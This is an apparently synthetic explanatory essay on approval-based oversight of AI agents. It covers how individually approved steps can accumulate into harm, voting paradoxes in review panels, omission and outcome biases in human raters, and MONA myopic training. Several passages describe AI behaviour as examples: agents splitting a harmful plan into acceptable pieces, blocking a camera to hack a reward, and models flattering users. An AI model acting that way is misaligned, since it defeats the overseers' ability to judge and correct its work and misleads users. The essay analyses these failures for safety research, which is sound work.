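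Someone who read either summary alone might well approve it. The first is generous and the second is cautious, but neither mentions nationality. Compared side by side, they show that the agent treats identical finances differently. The researchers could make this comparison because they had both versions of the application, but an ordinary loan officer would see only the real one.

Judging each summary more carefully wouldn't necessarily reveal the bias. Approving an act often means only that it is acceptable, and several different acts may be acceptable. Suppose a bank has 100 applications that a reasonable officer could either accept or reject, 50 from Welsh applicants and 50 from English ones. An agent accepts all the Welsh applications and rejects all the English ones. The overseer could approve every decision as acceptable on its own and still reject the policy.

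The overseer could rate each decision in light of the earlier ones and mark down rejections of English applicants once the pattern became clear. By then, some applicants would already have been refused loans. The overseer could also test the agent on invented applications before it handled real ones, changing one fact at a time, but this could reveal only patterns involving the facts that the overseer thought to change.

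## When approved steps add up to an unwanted outcome

Christiano claims in his 2014 essay that if the overseer, Hugh, is coherent, steps that he rates highly individually will lead to behaviour he approves of overall, just as steps that each maximise some quantity lead to behaviour that maximises it.

The claim holds if the overseer has a single scale of value for final results and rates each step by its Q-value on that scale, which here is the best result still within reach. For example, suppose an engineer values deleting a share *x* of a firm's tests at

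60*x* − 100*x*²

where the first term is the time saved and the second is the protection lost. The best share to delete is 30%, which is worth 9. An engineer who judged by this scale would approve small deletions up to about 30% and refuse the next one.

Many overseers have no such scale, or don't use it when they approve a step. A panel may not have one even if each member does.

### Losses too small to notice

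The best-known example is in the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). Someone wears a device that gives them a constant electric shock. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). They get $10,000 each time they turn it up by one, and they can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so the money seems worth taking every time. At 1,000, they have $10 million and would give it all back to end the pain.

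These preferences are circular, since the person prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. No single scale of value can fit them. If all the steps together make things worse by 1,000 points, the average step loses one point, so at least one step must be a loss. An overseer with a consistent scale would refuse that step. Philosophers disagree about whether the self-torturer has made a mistake by not having such a scale.

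Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy think the self-torturer should count the difference in pain between one setting and the next. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe their argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose the self-torturer first tries the settings in different orders and describes how each one feels. They might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" the rest, but call the next setting "slightly painful" only 96% of the time. This is evidence that the next setting hurts a little more. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a person may care only about how the pain feels now. They add that the puzzle remains even if each increase is just noticeable, because most people would accept slight extra pain for a large sum but wouldn't accept agony for any sum.

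Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article never ruins the project, but someone who always reads one more will never finish writing the book. A pattern of acts can therefore be irrational even if no single act in it is. The self-torturer has two vague projects, making money and living without much pain. No exact setting is the right place to stop, so the self-torturer is rational if they stop at any setting that serves both projects well enough.

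On this view, whether to accept an offer can depend on whether it comes alone or as part of a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has mild back pain and should accept $100,000 for a single injection that makes it imperceptibly worse. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets the earlier offers and has no reason to expect more. This person chooses reasonably every time and still ends up in agony. An overseer who sees only the current proposal is in a similar position. Thinking harder about that proposal may not help, because the overseer needs the record of earlier ones.

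Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their solution doesn't work for the self-torturer or for most vague projects. Elson adds that it would also fail if vague projects were examples of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Even if Elson is right and standard decision theory survives, an overseer still has to stop somewhere without being able to say why that step is worse than the one before.

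The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou points out that people sort options into categories, such as acceptable and terrible, as well as comparing them in pairs. A rational person shouldn't end up with a terrible option when an acceptable one was available, even if they preferred each step along the way. Designers could therefore ask the overseer both whether each step is worth taking and whether the state it leads to is acceptable in itself.

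### Three per cent at a time

Drift can also happen when the overseer notices every loss but compares it only with the current state. Suppose the engineer approves any cut of up to 3% of the remaining tests. Twenty such cuts leave 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the original tests. If the firm started with 1,000, the first cut removes 30 tests and the last removes about 17, so each proposal seems smaller than the one before. The engineer might well have refused a single proposal to delete 46%. An agent could also learn to divide a bad plan into acceptable pieces, which would be multi-step reward hacking.

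In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn described a similar problem as the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts his example, a slow and uncomfortable railway line that was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. People travelled by car, bus or plane when they could, so the line earned too little and the railway closed it in 1959, to the travellers' dismay. Kahn argued that people who make a hundred small choices wouldn't necessarily have voted for the combined result.

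Suppose 1,000 travellers would each pay $30 a year to keep the train available, but each buys only $10 worth of tickets. If the line costs $20,000 a year to run, it closes, even though it is worth $30,000 to them. Each traveller chose as if the train would still be there next time. The engineer makes a similar assumption when approving the deletion of a test because other tests cover the same feature. Those tests may cover it at the time of approval, but the agent may propose deleting them next.

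The engineer's problem should be easier to solve than the travellers', because the engineer decides on every cut, while no traveller could save the line alone. Environmental damage is often more like the travellers' case. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) reports that the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland between 1950 and 1970, through hundreds of separate decisions about small pieces of land. Odum thinks the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked.

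A safety method for AI agents can have a moving baseline too. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers score each action an agent might take, and compare the scores with those for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

U(*s*, *a*) − λ × Δ(*s*, *a*)

U is the agent's estimate of how useful action *a* is in state *s*. Δ is the sum of the differences between each overseer's scores for the action and for the cautious alternative. The weight on Δ is λ, which rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. This keeps the long-run average of harm at or below a chosen target. Overman and Bayati tested the method on code editing and text-based games, and harm rates came close to the targets.

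Δ compares each action with doing nothing in the current state. Suppose an overseer scores each state by the share of the original tests that are missing. Δ subtracts the share that would be missing anyway, so it counts only the latest cut. The penalty therefore falls from 0.03 for the first cut to about 0.017 for the twentieth, even though the total damage grows. If the score were the square of the missing share, Δ would instead rise from 0.0009 to about 0.015, but the designers would have to choose such a score deliberately.

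Adjusting λ might not stop the drift either. If "harm" means a bad event at a particular step, every cut may count as harmless. The designers could instead count harm at every step while more than 10% of the tests are missing, but once the agent had passed that point, doing nothing would count as harmful too. The guarantee requires that enough caution eventually keeps harm low, so the cautious alternative would have to include restoring tests.

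### Small risks, repeated

If each step is 99% safe and the risks are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An overseer who approves anything that is 99% safe therefore accepts a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a smoker who thinks one more cigarette is worth its tiny risk of cancer, but doesn't think a lifetime of smoking is worth the total risk. If every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same independent risk, every choice is identical, so standard decision theory allows the smoker only to smoke always or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, because smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting also seems reasonable.

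Accepting a high total risk is sometimes reasonable. Suppose each step gains 2 points but has a 1% chance of a failure that loses 100 points, and the work continues after a failure. Each step is worth 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 1 point on average, so 100 steps are worth 100 points. An overseer who accepts these numbers should accept the whole series, even though it will probably include a failure.

If an overseer approves 100 steps because each has a 99% chance of going safely, the chance that at least one fails is 63%, assuming the failures are independent. The approvals go wrong if the overseer would have refused that total risk when shown it directly. To keep the total risk to 5%, the overseer would have to refuse any step with a risk above about 1 in 1,950, and few people could judge a single step that precisely.

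### Three reviewers who each reject a different step

A panel can approve every step of a plan that all its members reject, even if each member is coherent. Suppose three reviewers score three proposed deletions by how much good or harm they expect:

| | Deletion A | Deletion B | Deletion C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Reviewer 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Reviewer 3 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
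| Vote | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Fails 0–3 |

The result depends on how strongly the reviewers object. If every −3 were −1, the package would be worth +1 to each of them and they would all approve it.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) gives an example with three voters and three offices. Each voter chooses a Republican for a different office and Democrats for the other two. Democrats win every office 2–1, although nobody voted for three Democrats. As Brams and colleagues stress, this shows only that the winning combination is nobody's first choice. The voters might still like it better than most alternatives.

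They also found a real case from 1990, when 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County decided on 28 propositions and no voter was on the winning side of all 28. However, 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers, so this is weak evidence that people disliked the overall result.

The reviewers could vote on whole packages instead, but 20 deletions can be combined into more than a million packages. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) studies voters who, like these reviewers, care more about some issues than others. It shows that finding a package that would beat each of the others in a majority vote is computationally hard.

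Adding up the scores is simpler. Each deletion in the table has a total of −1, so a panel that used totals would refuse all three. But a reviewer who wants to block a deletion can exaggerate, and the panel has to decide whether one person's −3 means the same as another's.

### Keeping track of the total

The engineer could compare each proposal with the starting state, so that the twentieth cut appears as a loss of 46% rather than 3%. This would reveal the drift, but the engineer would also need to ask whether the latest cut made things better. With the scale 60*x* − 100*x*², deleting 46% is still worth about 6.6, so the tests are better than they were at the start. An engineer who asked only whether this was still true would approve 30 cuts, by which time almost all the benefit would be gone.

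The starting state can also become a poor standard. If the firm stops selling a product, its tests should be removed, even if they make up a large share of the total. Someone then has to decide when to reset the starting state, and an engineer who resets it often is again measuring changes against a moving baseline.

A cumulative limit takes less judgment. A 10% limit allows three cuts, which leave 91.3% of the tests, and blocks a fourth, which would leave 88.5%. But the fourth cut might remove only duplicates, while one of the first three might have removed the only test of customers' payments. On the engineer's scale, stopping after three cuts achieves about half of the possible benefit. A higher limit would allow more of the benefit but also more of the harm. If the limit resets every three months, the firm could have only 66% of its tests left after a year.

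People may also be unwilling to keep to a limit when they reach it. Bratman suggests that the self-torturer should choose a setting in advance, such as 25, and stop there, because someone who goes past 25 has little reason to think they will stop later. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that stopping at 26 would be just as acceptable, and that a rational person can expect to stop before the pain becomes unbearable. Each view could be right about different people, and an engineer who has already raised the limit three times has some evidence that Bratman's applies to them.

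A 5% limit on total risk would allow five steps with a 1% risk each, but not six. After five safe steps, the sixth is no more dangerous than the first, so refusing it may seem arbitrary. The limit makes more sense if earlier steps could have caused harm that nobody has noticed. For example, deleting a test may have let through a fault that no customer has found yet.

Scheduled reviews let the overseer judge the whole result without checking the total at every step. If the engineer reviews the tests after every ten cuts, about 26% are gone by the first review. The agent should therefore keep copies of deleted tests so that the engineer can restore them. The engineer also has to compare the tests with the original set rather than the set at the last review, or the baseline will still move, just in larger steps. A panel can use a review to vote on the whole package as well as its parts.

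Reviews take time, and reviewers may not do them properly. Odum considers giving more power to higher-level environmental agencies, but observes that they get caught up in red tape and leave decisions to lower levels by default. A busy engineer could similarly approve a review without reading it.

Finally, the agent could ask the engineer to predict the end state before approving the first cut. The arithmetic is easy, and an engineer who sees that twenty cuts would leave 54% of the tests may set different terms. It is harder to forecast what the agent will propose later and how the engineer will respond. Asking "what if I always approved this?" can also make an overseer too cautious. Barry, for example, would refuse the single injection to avoid a series of them, even though nobody is going to offer him the series.

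### Whether looking ahead is enough

An overseer who considers later consequences at every step may not need these remedies. The engineer with a consistent scale doesn't need them because, if 44% of the tests are already gone, this engineer sees that another cut would reduce the value from about 7.1 to 6.6 and refuses it.

Without such a scale, the engineer can look ahead and justify approving a cut whatever they expect to happen next. If they expect to stop soon, one more cut seems harmless. If they expect the cuts to continue anyway, refusing one seems to achieve little. Tenenbaum and Raffman raise a related question when they ask why the self-torturer should refuse this offer because more will follow, when they will be free to refuse those later.

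Looking ahead saves the self-torturer from the worst result, but it makes their stopping point depend on where the dial ends. Suppose they prefer stopping at their current setting to ending up more than 50 settings higher, and otherwise prefer to take the money and continue. At 950, they would continue to 1,000. At 949, they would stop, because 1,000 is 51 settings away. By the same reasoning, they would stop at 898 and at every 51st setting below that, down to 31. Someone who starts at 0 and looks ahead will therefore turn the dial to 31 and stop. If the dial went up to 1,020, they would stop at 0 and earn nothing. The far end of the dial shouldn't matter to someone who will never go near it. And if they didn't know how many offers to expect, they couldn't start the calculation.

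An overseer who will accept a total risk of 5% also needs to remember the risks they have already accepted. If they consider only future risks, they can approve five steps, all of which turn out to be safe, then approve another five, and so on.

A panel can reach a bad outcome even if every member has perfect foresight. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* models rational voters who know one another's preferences and vote on a series of yes-or-no issues. The result can be near the bottom of every voter's ranking, and changing the order of the issues can't completely prevent this.

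A smaller example shows how foresight can lead a panel to a result that all its members like less than another. Suppose three reviewers vote on deletion A, then B, then C. They rank four packages as follows, and consider every other package worse:

- Reviewer 1: B only, A only, C only, B and C
- Reviewer 2: B and C, B only, A only, C only
- Reviewer 3: C only, B and C, B only, A only

All three reviewers prefer "B only" to "A only". But if they refuse A and approve B, reviewers 2 and 3 will also approve C. Reviewers 1 and 3 prefer "C only" to "B and C", so they would refuse B. Refusing A would therefore lead to "C only", while approving A leads to "A only", since nobody wants to add anything to it. Reviewers 1 and 2 prefer "A only" to "C only", so they approve A. The panel ends up with "A only" instead of "B only" because the reviewers can't commit to refusing C.

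### When an outcome target does better

An agent that pursues outcomes using one fixed utility function has no moving baseline. With the engineer's scale, it would delete about 30% of the tests and stop, even if the engineer would approve more deletions. It would also count repeated risks correctly if its utility function weighted failures correctly.

The agent's designers still need a utility function to give it, but none fits preferences like the self-torturer's. If they learn the function from people's choices, the result depends on which choices they collect. Suppose they ask the self-torturer only about neighbouring settings. Every answer favours the higher one, so the learned utility is highest at 1,000. The agent would turn the dial straight there, whereas a person approving one step at a time might at least notice the pain and stop. The designers would avoid this mistake if they also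 asked the self-torturer to compare settings that are far apart.

Designers can't always have the agent bring about the package that most of a panel prefers, because there may be no such package. There is none in the example with perfect foresight, where everyone prefers "B only" to "A only", but majorities prefer "A only" to "C only", "C only" to "B and C", and "B and C" to "B only". Brams and colleagues prove that their paradox generalises this kind of circle, which is known as the paradox of voting. The designers would have to decide how much each reviewer's preferences count before the agent had a target.

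## How people judge acts and their results

Most overseers in the examples so far rate an action by the results they expect from it. In experiments, real people often judge differently. Many consider causing harm worse than allowing the same harm, and many judge a decision by a result that depended on luck. An AI system trained on people's approval could learn both habits.

### Harm by recommendation and harm by silence

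Suppose John, an amateur tennis player, is about to play a final against the professional Ivan Lendl. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house dressing contains it. In one version, John recommends the dressing to Lendl. In another, Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. In both versions, John wants Lendl to fall ill, and Lendl does.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, showed 57 students several endings of this story side by side and asked them to rate John's morality in each from 0 (not immoral) to −100. Silence was rated as less bad than recommending the dressing by 37 students (65%), and only one did the reverse. In another story, a witness to a car accident protects the guilty driver by either lying to the police or keeping quiet, and 39 students (68%) rated silence as less bad. Among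 students who made a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points.

Psychologists call this tendency omission bias. People may show it because they think John wants the harm less when he stays silent. To test this, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of 36 new students, 33 considered John's intentions the same whether he spoke or not. Ten of these 33 still rated speaking as more immoral, and none rated silence as more immoral. A smaller share showed the bias than before, but the question was also different, so it is hard to say how much of the original gap came from beliefs about intention. Most students who showed the bias in the first experiment said that John did more to cause the illness by recommending the dressing than by staying silent.

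The bias also appeared in medical choices. Another 48 students considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that would stop the infection but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. They rated treating and doing nothing from −100 to 100, then did the same with the two risks swapped. Averaged over both versions, doing nothing scored 16 points higher. Students preferred the riskier option in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%) when that option was doing nothing, but in only 3 of 144 (2%) when it was treatment. Most students favored the safer option, but an agent that learned the others' preference for doing nothing would leave 1,000 infected patients with 200 expected cases of brain damage instead of 150.

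Critics suspected that omission bias depended on showing people the act and the omission together. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested this in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Ratings of immorality were still 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations higher for active harm. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 63% of the time, someone who read about an act would judge it more harshly than someone who read about an omission. Participants also thought the active harm was more intentional, so this experiment separates omission from intention less cleanly than the original did.

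The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller.

### Aversion to harmless acts

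People can also dislike an act that they know will harm nobody. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 108 people. Some performed pretend violence, such as firing a fake handgun into a man's face and smacking a lifelike doll against a table. Others watched someone else do these things, and the rest made similar but innocent movements, such as smacking a hand broom against the table to shake out dust. The experimenter stressed that the violence was not real.

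Blood vessels tend to resist the flow of blood more under stress, so the researchers measured this resistance in participants. Just before the act, it had risen by an average of 75 units in people about to perform pretend violence, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in those about to make innocent movements. The gap between performing and watching was a little over half a standard deviation. If the stress had come only from imagining an injury, watching should have been about as stressful as performing.

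The evidence has limits. The researchers left 33 people out of the physical measurements because of equipment faults and other problems, and performers reported no more negative feelings than watchers did. All but one of the participants also performed at least some of the acts. A system that learned from their stress would avoid hitting dolls, but it probably wouldn't if it learned from their considered judgment.

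Cushman (2013) explains such reactions using two kinds of algorithm from reinforcement learning. A model-based learner, like a goal-directed agent, chooses actions for their predicted outcomes. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation, based on past rewards, without recording why the action was good. For example, if the stored value is 1.3 and the action brings a reward of 2.0, the learner might raise the value to 1.5. It can then choose quickly, because it only has to compare stored values.

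Rats show the difference between valuing an action and valuing its outcome. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing after it has eaten until it no longer wants any. The food is now worth little to the rat, but the stored value of pressing the lever hasn't changed. Under other conditions, rats stop pressing, which suggests that they can also consider outcomes.

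Cushman thinks people's moral judgments use both systems. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but few would push a person in front of it to save five. Pushing someone resembles acts that have gone badly before, so it has a negative stored value, while flipping a switch doesn't. This could also help explain omission bias, since doing nothing gives the model-free system no action to react to. In experiments Cushman describes, people who said they would be upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were less willing to sacrifice one person for several. How upset they would be by seeing a footballer break a leg predicted their willingness only weakly, if at all.

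The theory doesn't explain why many acts that people find unpleasant, such as cleaning up vomit, don't seem wrong to them. There is also little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgments, as the theory suggests they should.

If Cushman is right, an overseer's quick approval works somewhat like a Q-function learned from experience. It may reflect consequences that the overseer no longer thinks about, which makes it useful in familiar situations. An engineer who once caused a failure by deleting a test just before a release may dislike every such deletion, even when the test is an exact duplicate of another.

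Quick reactions can also miss serious harm. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb doesn't look or feel like violence. This matters for AI agents because many act by sending text and commands. A command that deletes a firm's only test of customer payments can look just like one that deletes a duplicate test.

### Blaming a decision for bad luck

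Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation, along with other similar decisions. The patient was a 55-year-old man with a heart condition that caused chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

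Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 higher on average. They rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons and the failure higher in 9%. In the rest they gave equal ratings, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias, because the students already knew the risks the physician faced and learned nothing more from the result about whether the decision was sensible.

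An evaluator who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably consider the result. Suppose half of all surgeons choose their patients carefully and 5% of those patients die, while the other half choose carelessly and 20% die. One death raises the chance that a surgeon was careless from 50% to 80%, while one success lowers it only to about 46%. An overseer who can't see an AI agent's evidence may have a similar reason to rate the agent lower after a failure.

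Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap was larger:

| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Patient died | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

This is the only replication listed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. It used a single medical case and told every group the result, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

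When asked, Baron and Hershey's students said that results shouldn't affect their ratings, but most participants in the replication thought results should. Only 44 people said results shouldn't matter, and even they rated successful decisions 0.75 points higher. Telling overseers to ignore luck may therefore not be enough, especially if they don't agree that they should ignore it.

These ratings don't suit either target well. The physician's score drops by 1.36 points when the patient dies, but it shouldn't drop at all if people are judging a decision whose risks were known, and it should probably drop by much more if they are rating the outcome. If people gave the same two ratings whatever the risk, an operation that killed half its patients would still average 1.13, and an agent that sought high ratings might recommend it.

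### Answering for reasoning or for results

Judging people by results may still improve their later decisions, since luck tends to average out over many of them. Earlier research had warned that people judge worse when they have to answer for results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament, with more than a thousand forecasters randomly assigned to answer for their accuracy, for how they reasoned, for both or for neither.

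Forecasters held accountable for accuracy predicted more accurately than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people predict. Forecasters held accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning-only group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy-only group.

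Judging forecasters by results probably lets them discover methods that nobody thought to suggest. This resembles Ngo's argument that overseers who rate each action can't easily teach an agent strategies they don't understand. But forecasting tournaments give many clear results within months. When a decision happens only once, or its effects take decades to appear, luck doesn't average out, and an evaluator may have little to judge besides the reasoning.

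### Praise for doing better than before

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Some saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took an unnecessary detour, and others saw a "good" dog that took the best route.

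After two rounds, every dog took the detour. The trainers rated its first step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The average was 9.8 for the previously bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good dog. On average, the trainers therefore rewarded or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles an advantage function. Unlike the advantage that compares an action with the best one available, theirs compares it with what the agent usually does:

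advantage = Q-value of the action − average value of the agent's current behaviour

Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 8. The detour then has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 for the bad dog, which usually crosses the green squares, and 6 − 8 = −2 for the good dog, which usually takes the best route. Both advantages have the same sign as people's ratings. But the advantage is 0 for the alright dog, which always takes the detour, and people punished that dog. They seem to have cared about the best route as well as improvement.

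A developer who pooled these ratings might conclude that people disagreed about the detour, when they were comparing it with different past behaviour. The paper's training method, COACH, avoids this by using each rating to make the recent action more or less likely, rather than storing it as a lasting estimate of the action's value.

The researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. They also trained it with TAMER, the older method that estimates a score for each action. In one test, a trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by rewarding it many times. A single, weaker reward for staying still then lowered TAMER's estimate so much that the robot moved forward instead. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay. The comparison was informal, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

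### Total reward or regret

Developers usually assume, as in Van Roy's treasure example, that people comparing two short stretches of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward (its partial return). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead prefer the one with less regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available.

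When chance plays no part, the regret of a stretch is

value of its first state − (reward collected + value of its last state)

where the value of a state is the most reward available from there. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it collects −2 and still has three steps to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away from the goal, it also collects −2 but has seven steps to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial-return model predicts that people choose each stretch half the time. The regret model gives the better one a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

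The two models can also rank the same two behaviours in opposite orders. In one of the paper's examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. Another car scrapes the wall but narrowly avoids a crash. The first car has the higher reward so far, because it hasn't lost points for a scrape. The second has lower regret, and most people would probably prefer how it was driven.

Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid-world task and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also produced behaviour that suited people better. These preferences were closer to approval of the agent's decisions than to satisfaction with the rewards it had collected. Knox and colleagues later showed that misreading such preferences can cause problems, because agents that treated advantage as reward got stuck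 in loops.

The task had no element of chance, so it couldn't test whether people ignore luck. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has a one-in-10,000 chance of winning $1,000. Buying it loses 90 cents on average, so its regret is 0.9 whether or not it wins. Its partial return is 999 if it wins and −1 if it loses. Baron and Hershey's results suggest that many people would rate the purchase higher if the ticket won, contrary to the regret model. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their training and on how researchers ask.

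*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests this idea in three studies. It compares partial return and regret with the change in expected return, which is the reward collected plus any improvement in the agent's prospects. This measure is regret with the sign reversed, except that it also counts luck when a task involves chance. The researchers showed people the quantities behind a preference model, trained them to follow one, or changed the wording of the question. All three brought people's preferences closer to the chosen model. Developers can therefore partly choose what they measure, although people who don't know the best way to do a task will still struggle to judge regret.

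For language models, the choice matters less to the algorithm because, as the same paper notes, developers can derive the main fine-tuning method from either partial return or regret. It still matters when a person compares two answers, because they could judge how sensible the advice was, how well it would work or how pleasant it was to read.

### Flattering answers

People may approve of an answer that leads them to behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments on conflicts between people, with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model.

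Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They still rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on these ratings would make it more flattering.

The experiments measured what people intended to do rather than what happened to their relationships, and some participants may have been in the right. The results are strong evidence against using a user's immediate rating to measure what is good for them. They are weaker evidence against relying on the approval Christiano had in mind, which the overseer gives after hours of thought. Someone who learned that the model would have supported either side of the argument might rate its answer much lower.

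### Biases, duties and rights

Spranca and colleagues consider omission bias a mistake and cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that the difference between acting and not acting has no moral importance in itself. John has only a few ways of getting Lendl to eat the dressing and many ways of failing to stop him, but the number of ways doesn't seem to matter morally. They also suspect that the distinction is convenient, because people who feel responsible only for the harm they cause needn't do much to help others.

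They accept that the distinction between harmful acts and omissions often makes sense. People may fail to act because they don't know about a danger, and harmful acts usually show worse intentions. Precedent can matter too. If a dictator threatens to kill ten prisoners unless someone shoots one, refusing may discourage such threats. Their experiments tried to rule out these reasons.

Whether the remaining difference is a bias depends on people's goals. Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones, even if they still endorse it after reflection. Someone whose only goal is to prevent illness has no reason to treat John's two choices differently. But a person may also want not to deceive anyone, and John abuses Lendl's trust when he recommends the dressing. Other philosophers defend the distinction for reasons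 like this, though Spranca and colleagues reply that the intuitions behind such arguments could be biased too.

The medical case is harder to defend, because a patient who chooses a 20% risk of brain damage over a 15% risk isn't respecting anybody else's rights. An overseer could therefore be right to distinguish acts from omissions in the tennis story but wrong to do so in the medical case. Asking people to compare the options and explain their reasons could help to tell justified distinctions from mistaken ones, but it wouldn't settle every case. Spranca and colleagues asked students to do both, and many still rated the omission as less bad.

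Designers who target outcomes can try to include duties by counting broken promises, for example, as bad outcomes. An agent that minimized broken promises would then break one to stop two other people from breaking theirs. If only its own promises counted, it would break one today to avoid breaking two tomorrow. Many people would object to both choices because they think the agent should keep its current promise. An approval-directed agent that predicted this objection would keep the promise. If its overseer were one of the students who preferred doing nothing, it would also leave a patient with the larger risk of brain damage.

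## Training on approval instead of results

An agent trained on results can learn to make the results look good. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack single-step if one undesired action is enough to earn the high reward, and multi-step if it takes a combination of two or more steps. For example, an agent might block a camera and then do something the camera would have recorded.

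MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a form of myopic training, aims to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, including those the overseer would never recognise. Its use of approval draws on Christiano's proposal. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues say they assume that people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long sequence, and that single-step hacks usually do less harm than multi-step ones.

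### Two sources of foresight

When an agent takes action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + E[γ r(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + γ² r(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …]

Here γ is the discount factor, E is the expected value, and the sum runs to the end of the trajectory. Training therefore reinforces an early action that makes a large later reward possible, whether or not anyone understands the connection.

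MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r_I(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + r_A(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. All the foresight that training rewards now comes from the overseer. In practice, training works roughly like this:

1. The agent attempts the whole task.
2. The overseer rates each action without seeing what it led to.
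3. The training program cuts the attempt into single steps and treats each as if it were a complete task.
4. It reinforces each action according to that action's own score.

The overseer can take a lot of trouble over the forecast, such as commissioning research or asking the agent to explain its action. (Explanations help the overseer, but they also give the agent another way to win undeserved approval.)

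An agent trained this way can still do better than its overseer. Suppose an overseer can judge accurately how well they would do from any position in a game. An agent that always moves to the position from which the overseer would expect to do best will, on average, do at least as well as the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for any expert whose approval is based on how well they would do themselves. If approval is instead based on how well the best possible player would do, the agent plays optimally.

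### What the agent has an incentive to control

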